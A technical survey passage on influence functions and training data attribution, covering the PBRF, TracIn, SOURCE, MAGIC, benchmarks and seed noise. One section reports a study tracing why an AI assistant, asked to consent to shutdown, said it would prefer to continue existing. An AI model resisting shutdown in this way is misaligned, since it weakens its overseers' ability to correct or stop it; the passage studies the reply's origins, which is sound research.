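Take the average training loss L(θ) and subtract a little of the loss on one example z:

L(θ) − ε ℓ(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the ordinary training loss. At ε = 1/n the example's contribution cancels, which leaves the loss on the other examples. If r(ε) denotes the parameters that minimise this expression, then r(0) is the trained model, θ*, and r(1/n) is the leave-one-out model.

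The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇L(r(ε)) − ε ∇ℓ(z, r(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 that gives

H r′(0) = ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The influence function treats r as a straight line and reads off its value at 1/n:

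r(1/n) ≈ θ* + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

Removing an example shifts the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on that example, and the shift is larger along directions where the training loss is flat than where it is steep. Multiplying this shift by ∇B gives the predicted change in a behaviour B.

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, because it sets the gradient to zero. It also assumes that there is only one minimum, because it writes r(ε) as a function. This is true if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets this condition, but neural networks do not. Finally, the straight-line approximation assumes that 1/n is small. Despite these assumptions, retraining is still the standard way to introduce influence functions, and *Under the Influence*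 (2026) still derives the formula from the goal of predicting what retraining from scratch would do.

### A model that stopped at 0.25

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and always predicts θ. Its training data are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 1, and its gradient is θ − 1. Training starts at θ = −2 with a learning rate of 0.5. The first step moves θ to −0.5 and the second to 0.25, where training stops.

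How much did the 4 matter? Removing it changes θ by any of these amounts:

| Comparison | Change in θ |
|---|---|
| Rerun the same two steps without the 4 | −0.75 |
| Train to convergence with and without the 4 | −1 |
| Train to convergence without the 4, and compare with the stopped model | −0.25 |
| PBRF, no damping | −1.25 |
| PBRF, damping of 1 | −0.54 |
| Influence formula at the stopped model | −0.94 |

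The first three are kinds of retraining. Without the 4, two steps from −2 lead to −0.5, which is 0.75 below the stopped model. If both runs converge, θ is 0 without the 4 and 1 with it. The −0.25 compares the converged model without the 4 to the stopped model with it, so it combines +0.75 from extra training with −1 from removing the 4. If the original run had stopped after one step, at −0.5, the same comparison would have given +0.5, even though removing the largest number lowers the average.

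For the influence formula, H is 1 everywhere. At the stopped model, the gradient of the loss on the 4 is 0.25 − 4 = −3.75, and dividing by n = 4 gives −0.94. At the true minimum, the formula would have given −0.75, while the correct answer is −1. That error comes from treating the removal of a quarter of the data as a small change, and it would vanish in a large dataset. Stopping early causes a different problem. The −0.94 is a linear approximation to the undamped PBRF, defined below, and doesn't estimate any of the three retraining answers, although it happens to be close to −1.

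### Five steps away from retraining

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference between leave-one-out retraining and the influence formula into five parts. It calls the first three "gaps", because each is the difference between the answers to two different questions, and the last two "errors".

The warm-start gap is the difference between the results of retraining from the original random parameters (a cold start) and from the trained parameters (a warm start). Leave-one-out retraining normally uses a cold start, but the influence function formula describes how parameters move from their trained values, so it corresponds more naturally to a warm start. With a strongly convex loss, both starts lead to the same minimum, but a neural network may reach a different minimum from each.

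The proximity gap comes from damping. The Hessian of a neural network often has directions with zero or negative curvature, where the formula breaks down. Researchers therefore add a number λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing H with H + λI, usually to fix this numerical problem. This is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² to the training loss. The damped formula therefore instead estimates how the model would respond if this penalty pulled its parameters back towards their current values.

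The non-convergence gap is the extra training in the −0.25. If a run stopped at parameters θˢ, short of a minimum, then continuing it without the example mostly finishes the interrupted training. Bae and colleagues regard this as a nuisance. To remove it, they replace the training loss with one that the stopped model already minimises. The result is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the change in a model when one example is down-weighted while predictions and parameters are held close to their current values. The new parameters are the θ that minimises

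(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here f(θ, x) is the network's output on input x. D is the Bregman divergence. For a new output y, a current output yˢ and a correct answer t, it is

D(y, yˢ) = ℓ(y, t) − ℓ(yˢ, t) − ∇ℓ(yˢ, t)·(y − yˢ)

D is the height of the loss above its tangent at the current output. It is zero when the output has not changed and cannot be negative for the usual losses. For squared error and for cross-entropy (the usual loss for language models), minimising D amounts to training on the model's own current predictions instead of the real labels. So the first term of the PBRF keeps the predictions where they are, the second makes the model worse on z, and the third keeps the parameters nearby.

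In the one-parameter model, D is ½(θ − 0.25)² for every data point. With ε = ¼ and no damping, the minimum is at θ = −1, a change of −1.25. With a damping of 1, the minimum is at θ = −0.29, a change of −0.54. If the original run had converged, the undamped PBRF would have given a change of −1, the same as retraining. In this case, the whole difference between the undamped PBRF and retraining therefore comes from early stopping.

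Linearisation error comes from using a straight-line approximation, and accounts for the difference between −1.25 and −0.94. Solver error arises because nobody can invert the curvature matrix of a large network exactly, so programs approximate the result, for instance with the LiSSA algorithm.

Converged retraining without the 4 ends at θ = 0 from either start. With a damping of 1, adding the proximity penalty moves the answer to 0.14. Replacing the training loss with the divergence then moves it to −0.29, and the linear approximation moves it to −0.22. The largest change is the second, which comes from non-convergence.

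### Which steps are large

Bae and colleagues measured all five on real models. They trained each model, deleted 20 examples one at a time, and computed every intermediate version. The table gives the average distance between the outputs of successive versions on the training data. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and Penn Treebank is a collection of English text.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
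|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Small network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
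| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Numbers are comparable only within a row, because the models produce different kinds of output. For logistic regression, the formula predicts the result of retraining. For the other models, most of the discrepancy comes from the three gaps, though not always from all of them. For AlexNet, almost all of it comes from the warm start, and the proximity gap is negligible. The two errors are largest for the transformer, the only language model in the set, but they are still much smaller than its gaps.

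They also compared the formula's predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes for five networks on MNIST. The predictions correlated with the PBRF at 0.81 to 0.99, with cold-start retraining at −0.55 to 0.45, and with warm-start retraining at −0.28 to 0.51.

The cold-start networks in these retraining experiments trained for 1.5 times as many epochs as the original (an epoch is one pass through the data), so their figures include the effect of extra training, as the −0.25 does in the example. The most natural kind of retraining is to rerun the same recipe without the training example and stop at the same point as before, which corresponds to the −0.75. The experiments did not include this case, so they don't show how well influence functions predict it.

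Another test suggests that the extra training matters a good deal. Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the stopped model, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference. In the one-parameter model, two more steps take θ to 0.81 with the 4 and to 0.06 without it, a difference of −0.75. On four datasets, the formula's correlation was 0.52 to 0.92 with this difference and 0.05 to 0.44 with the result of ordinary warm-start retraining.

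More damping reduces both linearisation and solver error but widens the proximity gap. A researcher can therefore get a more accurate estimate by asking about a smaller movement of the parameters, but that question may be further from the one she wanted to answer.

### Was the question made to fit the answer?

One possible objection to the PBRF is that it was chosen to fit the estimator. Bae and colleagues began with an estimator that failed to estimate what it was meant to, then looked for a quantity that it estimates well. High correlations with the PBRF are less impressive when it was chosen this way. Hernán and colleagues object to the while-on-treatment strategy in clinical trials on similar grounds.

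The complaint is reasonable, because a model that learned an example and then got worse at it may differ from a model that never saw it. Suppose a network learned a distinction from one document early in training and later used it on thousands of others. The PBRF keeps the network's predictions on those later documents close to their current values, so it preserves much of the first document's effect. Leave-one-out retraining would lose that effect, unless the network learned the same distinction from other documents.

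Bae and colleagues reply that most uses of influence functions do not need exact retraining. They gave random labels to 10% of a set of MNIST digits and ranked the examples by their influence on themselves. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF's ranking uncovered over 80% of the wrong labels, whereas checking a random 20% would find about 20% of them. The influence formula gave similar results with much less computation.

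This is good evidence that the scores are useful for cleaning data, but weaker evidence about the PBRF as a counterfactual, because a wrong label is an unusually local problem. A mislabelled example conflicts with what the model has learned from similar examples, and its own loss tends to have a large gradient. A simpler score, such as the loss itself, might also have found many of the bad labels, but the only baseline was random inspection.

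The PBRF meets the basic requirement for an estimand because anyone can define and compute it without using the influence formula, so it is a fair standard for comparing approximations. But it doesn't turn an influence score into a claim about retraining, and its definition depends on the damping value, λ. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) note in *Steering by Influence* that with very large damping the score reduces to plain gradient similarity. Changing the damping moves the score between describing a single training step and describing parameters that settle into a minimum. These two processes gave nearly unrelated rankings in the tests by Li and colleagues, so an influence score published without its damping value is not fully defined.

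Dixon and colleagues deliberately ask the local question. They want to shift a language model's internal activity towards a concept while the model runs, so they score each example text by how much giving it extra weight would strengthen the concept with little disturbance to the model's other behaviour. They don't need to know what retraining would do for this purpose, yet they too introduce influence functions as a way to avoid "retraining from initialisation". *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) reports that there is still "no universal consensus" on how to interpret the scores in neural networks.

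### How long a prediction lasts

The PBRF defines the response by where the parameters end up and ignores the steps that training would take to get there. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) follow those steps in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. They prove that the lack of convexity matters less than people had thought. If the gradient is zero at some point and the Hessian there is invertible, slightly reweighting the data produces exactly one zero-gradient point nearby. The classical formula gives the approximate position of this new point, but retraining is not guaranteed to reach it.

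TracIn, which adds up effects over the training run, seems to avoid this problem. Schioppa and colleagues show that it omits a term. Let sₜ be the rate at which the parameters after t steps change with ε. Differentiating the update rule of gradient descent gives

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + η∇ℓ(z, θₜ) − ηHₜsₜ

where Hₜ is the Hessian at step t. TracIn keeps the first two terms on the right, which add up the direct pushes from the example. The third describes how a change at one step alters the gradients at all later steps. Without it, a push at the beginning of training counts just as much as an equal push at the end.

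In the one-parameter model, the loss on the 4 has a gradient of −6 at the first step and −4.5 at the second. TracIn's sum is 0.5 × (−6 − 4.5) = −5.25, and multiplying by ε = ¼ gives −1.31. The missing term halves the first step's contribution, which changes the total to −0.94. This matches the influence formula's result only by coincidence. The rerun gave −0.75, and the remaining difference again comes from treating a quarter of the data as a small change.

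The missing term shrinks earlier changes here because the curvature is positive. Where the curvature is negative, it makes them grow. The most negative curvature in the ResNet image classifier that Schioppa and colleagues studied was about −5, while the usual penalty on large parameters was around 0.0001, far too small to offset it. They prove that after T steps the gap between the original run and the reweighted one satisfies

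‖θ_T(ε) − θ_T(0)‖ ≤ CεS(1 + e^(2AS))

S is the sum of the learning rates so far, C limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient change as the parameters move. The exponential doesn't prove that runs diverge, because it is only part of an upper bound. In the one-parameter model, the bound grows forever while the actual difference settles at −1.

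Most of the evidence therefore comes from the experiments. Schioppa and colleagues took partly trained models, gave extra weight to 16 training examples and continued training, with the same batches in the same order as the unmodified run. They used BERT, a language model, for sentiment classification and a ResNet for CIFAR-10. In both, the distance from the unmodified run grew exponentially with S, quickly at first and then more slowly.

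Next they tested whether influence scores predicted changes in loss. They slightly reduced the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and at every later step compared the actual changes in loss on 16 test examples with the predicted ones. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and stayed around zero. For the ResNet, it peaked lower and declined steadily.

They conclude that influence functions can predict, at most, the effect of a limited stretch of fine-tuning on reweighted data, and that testing them against retraining from scratch is a mistake. They then used short fine-tuning runs to correct misclassifications. For each error, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, relabelled them with the answer they wanted, and trained for up to 50 steps. On BERT this corrected mistakes far more reliably than doing the same with random examples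 that shared the wrong label, but on the ResNet it raised the success rate by only 2% on average.

Schioppa and colleagues also criticise Bae and colleagues for relying on convexity, which is only partly fair. At the stopped model, the PBRF's objective has curvature G + λI, where the Gauss-Newton matrix G is a version of the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. G has no negative curvature for the usual losses, so any positive damping λ makes the objective convex near the stopped model. The objective may not be convex further away, and real training does not include the terms that keep the model close to where it stopped.

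### What influence functions found in large language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, many times larger than in any earlier work. It relied mainly on EK-FAC, a fast approximation of the inverse curvature matrix that treats the network's layers separately.

One search for influential training sequences started from a conversation in which somebody asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it replied that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million parameters, the sequences with the most influence on that reply mostly just shared words with it. One was a news item about a coalition government with "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction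 scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks its crew why they have to leave.

The evidence suggests that giving the scene more weight, while holding the pretrained model's other predictions and its parameters close to their current values, should make the reply more likely. It does not establish the broader claim that the assistant resisted shutdown because its developers had trained it on science fiction. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge most of the differences between these two claims. They checked EK-FAC against the PBRF, not against retraining, and only on models of up to 810 million parameters. For the largest of these models, they had to approximate the PBRF itself. They also say that they do not address how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they ultimately care about.

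The reply also came from a different model than the four the researchers analysed. Those four were smaller and had only been pretrained, while the assistant that gave the reply had been fine-tuned. The scores therefore concern how a pretrained model became able to give such a reply, not why the assistant gave it. They cover only the parameters in the multilayer perceptron layers and only a fraction of the training text, so the researchers probably missed more influential sequences than the ones they report.

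The small size of the scores is another reason not to attribute a reply to a single document. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the reply by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plot the distribution of scores for eight queries. No sequence scored as high as 1 for any of them, and scores above 0.1 were rare. At 0.1, removing a sequence would lower the reply's probability by roughly 10%. Grosse and colleagues infer that the replies drew on many sequences together, which fits the earlier warning that a group of sequences can have a large effect even when each one has a tiny effect.

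They found no training texts about complex plans near the top of the list, though one might expect some if the assistant's objection to shutdown came from sophisticated reasoning about its goals. They call this "weak evidence" against the planning hypothesis. It can only be weak, because a planning ability learned from a vast number of texts might leave no single text with a high score. The Gauss-Newton matrix also assumes that outputs respond linearly to parameters, so by their own account the method cannot represent learning in which several parts of a network have to change together. Their example is induction heads, components that continue a pattern by copying from earlier in the text. If planning develops in a similar way, influence functions would be poorly suited to finding its origins.

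Their finding on word order is more robust because it has been checked by outside work, which most influence results still lack. A training sequence had a substantial influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the completion. Other researchers later trained models on statements of the form "A is B" and found that the models often failed to learn "B is A".

### A cloud of models instead of one

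Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse Hessian altogether. They consider a cloud of models around the trained one, in which a model with parameters w has a probability proportional to

exp(−Σ ℓᵢ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − θˢ‖²)

so that models with a low training loss and parameters near θˢ are the most common. The influence of example i on a behaviour B is then

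−Cov(ℓᵢ(w), B(w))

where Cov is the covariance across the cloud. If models that do better on the example also tend to do better on the query, the two are related. This covariance is exactly the rate at which the cloud's average behaviour would change if the example had slightly more weight. Kreer and colleagues show that its leading term is the damped classical formula, with γ in the role of damping, and that it also includes higher-order effects that the straight line misses. Because it needs neither a minimum nor an invertible Hessian, they can compute it at any point during training.

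However, the Bayesian version measures something different from the PBRF when training has stopped early. In the one-parameter model, γ = 4 corresponds to a damping of 1, because the cloud uses the sum of the four losses and not their average. The cloud then centres on 0.625 instead of 0.25, since the real training data pull it towards the mean. The Bayesian version predicts that removing the data point 4 will change the cloud's average by −0.42, compared with −0.47 for the damped influence formula and −0.54 for the PBRF. The difference is modest here, but the PBRF was designed to exclude the effect of unfinished training, and the Bayesian version includes some of it.

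Kreer and colleagues say that the definition of what they measure includes γ and a second setting, which controls how strongly the training loss shapes the cloud. They also say that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose either setting. Sampling is also a problem because standard guarantees that the samples come from the intended cloud may not hold for neural networks.

Kreer and colleagues did, however, test their scores against retraining. They trained small image classifiers, with about two million parameters, on many random subsets of the data and checked how well the summed scores predicted the resulting losses. Bayesian influence did about as well as EK-FAC, and both beat two simpler methods. This suggests that Schioppa and colleagues go too far in ruling out retraining from scratch as a test. Influence scores can be informative about what happens when researchers leave out large parts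 of the data, even if they fail to track the effect of slightly reweighting one example in a single run. Retraining language models would have taken too much compute, so for those Kreer and colleagues compared only the methods' computing requirements and some individual results.

Because influence can be measured at any checkpoint, it can also be tracked during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) does this for a toy model, using Bayesian influence, actual retraining and the classical formula with several damping values. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) warns against treating the sizes of Bayesian scores from different checkpoints as points on one continuous scale. The sampled models change with the checkpoint, so each score measures influence at its own checkpoint. The paper therefore compares original training responses with rewritten ones at the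 same checkpoint, using the same sampled models.

Another recent paper, *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), keeps the PBRF as the target and tries to estimate it better when many examples are removed at once. The usual method adds up the examples' individual scores, all computed with the same inverse-curvature matrix, but Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error rises sharply as the group grows. The new method splits the group into clusters and reweights their contributions. If it works, it reduces the error in estimating the PBRF for a group, but not the gaps between the PBRF and retraining.

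## Is the question about one training run or all the runs that could have happened?

Two models trained on the same data with different seeds may hardly differ, or one may give dangerous advice where the other refuses. Anyone who asks about "the model we would have had without this document" therefore has to decide whether to keep the seed fixed or consider all the seeds that could have been used.

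Write B(D, s) for the behaviour of a model trained on data D with seed s, and D∖z for the same data without example z. There are three natural targets:

- The fixed-run effect is B(D∖z, s) − B(D, s), for the one seed the developers actually used.
- The average effect is E[B(D∖z, s)] − E[B(D, s)], where E averages over seeds.
- The distributional effect compares the whole spread of B(D, s) over seeds with the whole spread of B(D∖z, s).

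Suppose a developer trains 100 models on data that include a certain document, and let B be the fraction of dangerous requests that a model refuses. Half of the models never refuse (B = 0), and half always refuse (B = 1). The developer then repeats all 100 runs without the document, and every model refuses half the time (B = 0.5).

| Target | Effect of removing the document |
|---|---|
| Fixed run | +0.5 for half the runs, −0.5 for the other half |
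| Average | 0 |
| Distribution | Variance falls from 0.25 to 0 |

Someone investigating a released model that never refuses needs the fixed-run effect, which is +0.5. The average effect of zero would wrongly suggest that the document was harmless. Someone comparing datasets or training recipes for future models usually uses the average, because they have no particular run in mind. But a developer who plans to train once and release the result needs the distribution across runs, because there is an even chance that the model will never refuse.

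The distribution also doesn't show the fixed-run effects. If removing the document turned every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, the results of all 100 models would change, but the distribution would stay the same.

If an example is deleted from the training data, reusing the seed doesn't guarantee that the rest of the run stays the same, because the deletion can change how the other examples are batched (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025, *Distributional Training Data Attribution*). A cleaner comparison leaves the example in place and gives it zero weight. Even this assumes that the other data stay the same, which may be false if the model produces some of them.

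### Differentiating through a training run

Unrolled differentiation estimates the fixed-run effect without retraining. It treats the run as one long formula that leads from the starting parameters to the final ones, and calculates how the result would change if one example had slightly less weight throughout. The recursion in Schioppa and colleagues' analysis of TracIn does this one step at a time. Written out in full, it is a sum over the steps at which the example appeared. If example z is in a batch of b examples at step k, that step contributes

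(η/b) J_{T−1} ⋯ J_{k+1} ∇ℓ(z, θₖ), where Jₜ = I − ηHₜ

The gradient is the example's contribution to the update at step k, and each J determines how much of a change remains after a later step. In the one-parameter model from the previous section, the first step contributes −0.38 and the second −0.56, which add up to the −0.94 found there.

Rerunning that model's training without the 4 changed θ by −0.75, but that rerun averaged the loss over the three remaining numbers. Unrolling gives the 4 zero weight and still divides the total loss by four. A rerun that does the same changes θ by −1.03, which is the change that −0.94 approximates. θ would eventually converge to 0 in both reruns, so the difference between them matters here only because training stopped early.

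Trajectory-specific leave-one-out measures the effect of only one use of the example. It leaves the example out of one step and keeps every other step's batch the same. In the one-parameter model, leaving the 4 out of the first step changes the final θ by −0.38, and leaving it out of the second changes it by −0.56. The second use has a larger effect, even though its gradient is smaller, because no later step shrinks that effect. The two effects add up to −0.94, not the −1.03 from leaving the 4 out of both steps, because the 4 has a larger gradient at the second step if it was left out of the first.

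In-Run Data Shapley also concerns a single run. At each step, it uses the Shapley formula to divide the change in behaviour among the examples in the batch, then adds up each example's shares over the run. If the behaviour is θ itself, the 4 receives +1.31 and each of the three 0s receives +0.31. These add up to 2.25, the full change from the starting value of −2 to the final 0.25. The shares account for the run that happened, but they don't estimate where it would have ended without the 4, because the method calculates each step's shares from the current parameters without accounting for how later steps would have responded.

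Unrolling doesn't assume that the training loss has a single minimum or that the model has reached one, and it accounts for the learning rate and for when each example appeared. But the straightforward method takes a lot of memory because it stores the parameters at every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest model to which anyone had applied unrolling exactly had 300,000 parameters.

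### SOURCE and the length of the run

SOURCE, a method from Bae, Lin and colleagues, needs fewer resources. They divide the run into a few segments, such as early, middle and late, and assume that the gradients and curvature vary around fixed averages within each segment. They can then estimate those averages from a handful of saved checkpoints.

Take a direction in parameter space where the loss has curvature σ, and a segment of K steps with learning rate η. SOURCE multiplies the example's average gradient in that direction by

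(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

Where the loss curves sharply, SOURCE multiplies the gradient by about 1/σ, the inverse curvature in the influence formula. Where the loss is nearly flat, it multiplies the gradient by about ηK, because K steps can move the parameters only a limited distance. With η = 0.1, K = 100 and σ = 0.01, the undamped influence formula would multiply the gradient by 100, but SOURCE multiplies it by 9.5.

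Adding a damping of 1/(ηK), or 0.1, to the curvature gives 9.1, which is nearly the same. A damped influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with one segment. Researchers otherwise tune the damping by hand, but this gives them a principled reason to set it according to the run's length and learning rate.

When training is divided into several segments, SOURCE also multiplies each segment's contribution by e^(−ηKσ) for every later segment, to account for what that later training erases. This lets a researcher estimate how much a document from a first stage of training still matters after a second stage on other data. Ordinary influence functions cannot separate the stages. Bae, Lin and colleagues tested this on image classifiers trained on two datasets in turn, and SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than the older methods. It also did best on networks trained for only three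 epochs on partly corrupted data. Influence functions did worse than TracIn on those networks, although they had done better than TracIn on networks trained for longer.

SOURCE, a method based on unrolling, estimates an average effect over the random choice of batches, with the starting parameters held fixed. Bae, Lin and colleagues say they target this average because the effect on any single run "may be noisy and idiosyncratic". SOURCE can be computed without knowing when in a segment an example appeared. Researchers who also want an average over starting parameters can compute the scores for several trained models and average them.

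### What the usual benchmark rewards

Most comparisons of attribution methods now use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. Researchers draw random subsets S₁ to Sₘ of the training data, train on each subset and record the behaviour B. An attribution method gives each example i a score τᵢ, and its prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is

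ρ({B(S₁), …, B(Sₘ)}, {Σ_{i∈S₁} τᵢ, …, Σ_{i∈Sₘ} τᵢ})

averaged over test inputs. Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order. Since only the order counts, a method that overstates every effect tenfold can still score 1.

The formula doesn't specify how to handle seeds. Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each with half the data, trained five models on each subset and averaged the five results. Their version therefore gives higher scores to methods that predict the average effect.

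Averaging over five models matters because seed noise limits the score even a perfect method could get. If changing the seed adds as much variance to the behaviour as changing the subset does, a perfect predictor of the average would have an ordinary correlation of about 0.71 with single runs and about 0.91 with the means of five.

Their attribution method, TRAK, is also designed to estimate averages. It treats the network as linear around its final parameters, which turns training into a form of logistic regression, for which a good formula for leave-one-out effects exists. It compresses the gradients with a random projection to reduce computation. Then it combines the results from several models, each trained on a random part of the data, to reduce variation between seeds. TRAK scored about as well as datamodels while using, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation.

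### MAGIC and the fixed run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, argue that people often want to know about a specific model, and that methods aimed at the average cannot tell them. If P is a prediction of the behaviour B, its expected squared error over seeds is

E[(P − B)²] = (P − E[B])² + Var(B)

A better method can shrink the first term but not the second, which comes from the seeds. The second term is 0.25 for the refusal models trained with the document. It falls to zero once researchers fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so perfect prediction becomes possible in principle.

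Predicting the effect in one particular run is also harder than predicting the average effect over all possible runs. Someone who can predict the effect in every run can average those predictions to get the average effect, but can't work out from an average of zero that the effect was +0.5 for one model and −0.5 for another.

MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the final behaviour with respect to every example's weight. It works backwards from the final model. At each step it reloads the parameters and the batch, calculates how much each example's weight at that step affected the final behaviour, and passes the derivative back to the previous step. It reloads old parameters in a way that makes memory grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Ilyas and Engstrom call the result the exact influence function. It agrees with the inverse-curvature formula for a convex loss trained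 to its minimum, but the two can differ greatly for a typical neural network.

They then removed random sets containing 1% of the training data, retrained with everything else fixed, and computed the LDS for MAGIC and for existing methods, namely TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96, while the existing methods scored 0.25. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing.

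These results are impressive, but part of the gap comes from specification mismatch, because TRAK estimates an average over seeds and was tested here on predicting a single run. The experiment can't separate this mismatch from approximation error. One could estimate how much each contributes by averaging MAGIC's scores over many seeds and comparing them with TRAK's on the benchmark TRAK was designed for.

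A high LDS on random removals also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for larger removals or for groups removed on purpose. MAGIC's predictions got worse as the share of removed data rose to 20%, because a derivative gives only a straight-line approximation. Redundant examples could cause a similar problem even when the removal is small. In the earlier example of a fact with five copies, a random 1% of a large dataset would contain all five about once in ten billion draws, so the benchmark would almost never test the effect of removing all of them.

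The main restriction is that the training procedure must be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard procedures are not smooth. Researchers can often find a smooth variant, or train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, though MAGIC then cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps. These options work for developers who plan ahead, but someone investigating a released model has to take the run as it was. If that run wasn't smooth, the fixed-run effect still exists, but no simple formula is likely to predict it.

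Computation need not be a major obstacle for small models. MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, which came to 15 minutes on one graphics processor for the CIFAR-10 classifier. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single question, but they need little extra computation for each new one, whereas MAGIC has to repeat its work. For a large language model, tracing one answer through all of pretraining would take as much computation as several pretraining runs. Both language models in the experiments had already been pretrained, so MAGIC attributed their behaviour only to the fine-tuning data.

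### How large is seed noise?

Bae, Lin and colleagues found that every method they tested did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example, known as leave-one-out prediction. Earlier researchers had seen the same result and often concluded that influence functions fail at this task. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest instead that the predictions look poor because the effect of one example is tiny compared with the differences between training runs with different seeds.

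One experiment trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, using 500 seeds. For each of four training examples, it trained the network another 500 times without that example and compared the results with the predictions of exact unrolled differentiation. Across individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. After averaging over seeds, the correlation rose with the number of seeds and approached 0.9 at several hundred.

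That is good evidence that seed noise was hiding the effects, but weaker evidence that the predictions are accurate, because a correlation across four removed examples can be high by chance.

Detecting the average effect of a single training example can take many runs. Let d be that effect and σ the standard deviation of the behaviour across seeds. With n independent runs that include the example and n that don't, the difference between the group means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For d to be twice its standard error, n must be 8(σ/d)². If d is a tenth of σ, that means 800 runs in each group.

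Removing more data at once makes the effect larger and easier to detect, which is one reason benchmarks use large subsets. Fixing the run removes the noise entirely, but it also changes the question to one about that run instead of all the runs that could have happened.

### Predicting the whole distribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose making the distribution itself the target. They define the distributional influence of an example as

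Δ(distribution of B with the example, distribution of B without it)

where Δ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. It could be the difference in means, which gives the average effect up to its sign, or the change in variance. A third option is the Wasserstein distance, which for a single number amounts to sorting the results of both sets of runs, pairing them in order and taking the root mean square of the gaps. In the refusal example every gap is 0.5, so the distance is 0.5 even though the means are equal.

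The distribution can be estimated without retraining by taking models trained with many seeds and shifting each one by the change that unrolled differentiation predicts. The shifted models need to resemble the retrained ones only as a collection, not seed by seed. In a test with 50 seeds on the concrete data, with a random 10% of the examples removed, the predicted outputs were closer to the retrained models' outputs than the original outputs were, both in their means and in Wasserstein distance.

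The main theorem connects this approach to influence functions. Unrolled differentiation tracks s, the accumulated effect of the example. Each step adds η∇ℓ to s and subtracts ηHs. If training converges, the two terms cancel, so s = H⁻¹∇ℓ, which is the influence formula.

Like Schioppa and colleagues' result on reweighting, this argument doesn't need a convex loss, so each run can settle in a different minimum. The theorem does need other conditions:

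- The learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the parameters stay bounded.
- The run ends at a local minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some direction, s would grow without limit.
- The removed example does not push the parameters along directions in which the loss is flat at the minimum. Otherwise each step would add to s and nothing would shrink it.
- The curvature in the other directions stays clear of zero, and gradient descent converges quickly enough once it is near a minimum.

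So the theorem doesn't require convexity, but it still requires convergence. It doesn't cover a model whose training stopped early, which is the case the PBRF was meant to handle. In a test on a very small network, predictions from influence functions and unrolled differentiation had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The influence formula omits a leftover component of s along the flat directions, but this component had almost no effect on the outputs.

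Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that influence functions are "secretly distributional". The theorem alone does not show that influence functions predict distributions better than fixed runs, because it concerns the derivative of each run separately. If those derivatives gave accurate predictions, they would do so for fixed runs as well as for distributions. The evidence for a difference comes mainly from experiments.

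In the most direct of these, researchers trained an image classifier on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with ten seeds. They then used influence functions to choose 5,000 images whose removal should improve the classifier. In one version, they chose a separate set for each seed, based on that seed's model. In the other, they averaged the influence scores over the ten models and removed the same 5,000 images for every seed. Both versions gave higher accuracy than training on all the data, but removing the shared set improved accuracy more on average. If influence functions were accurate for individual runs, choosing images separately for each seed should have worked at least as well.

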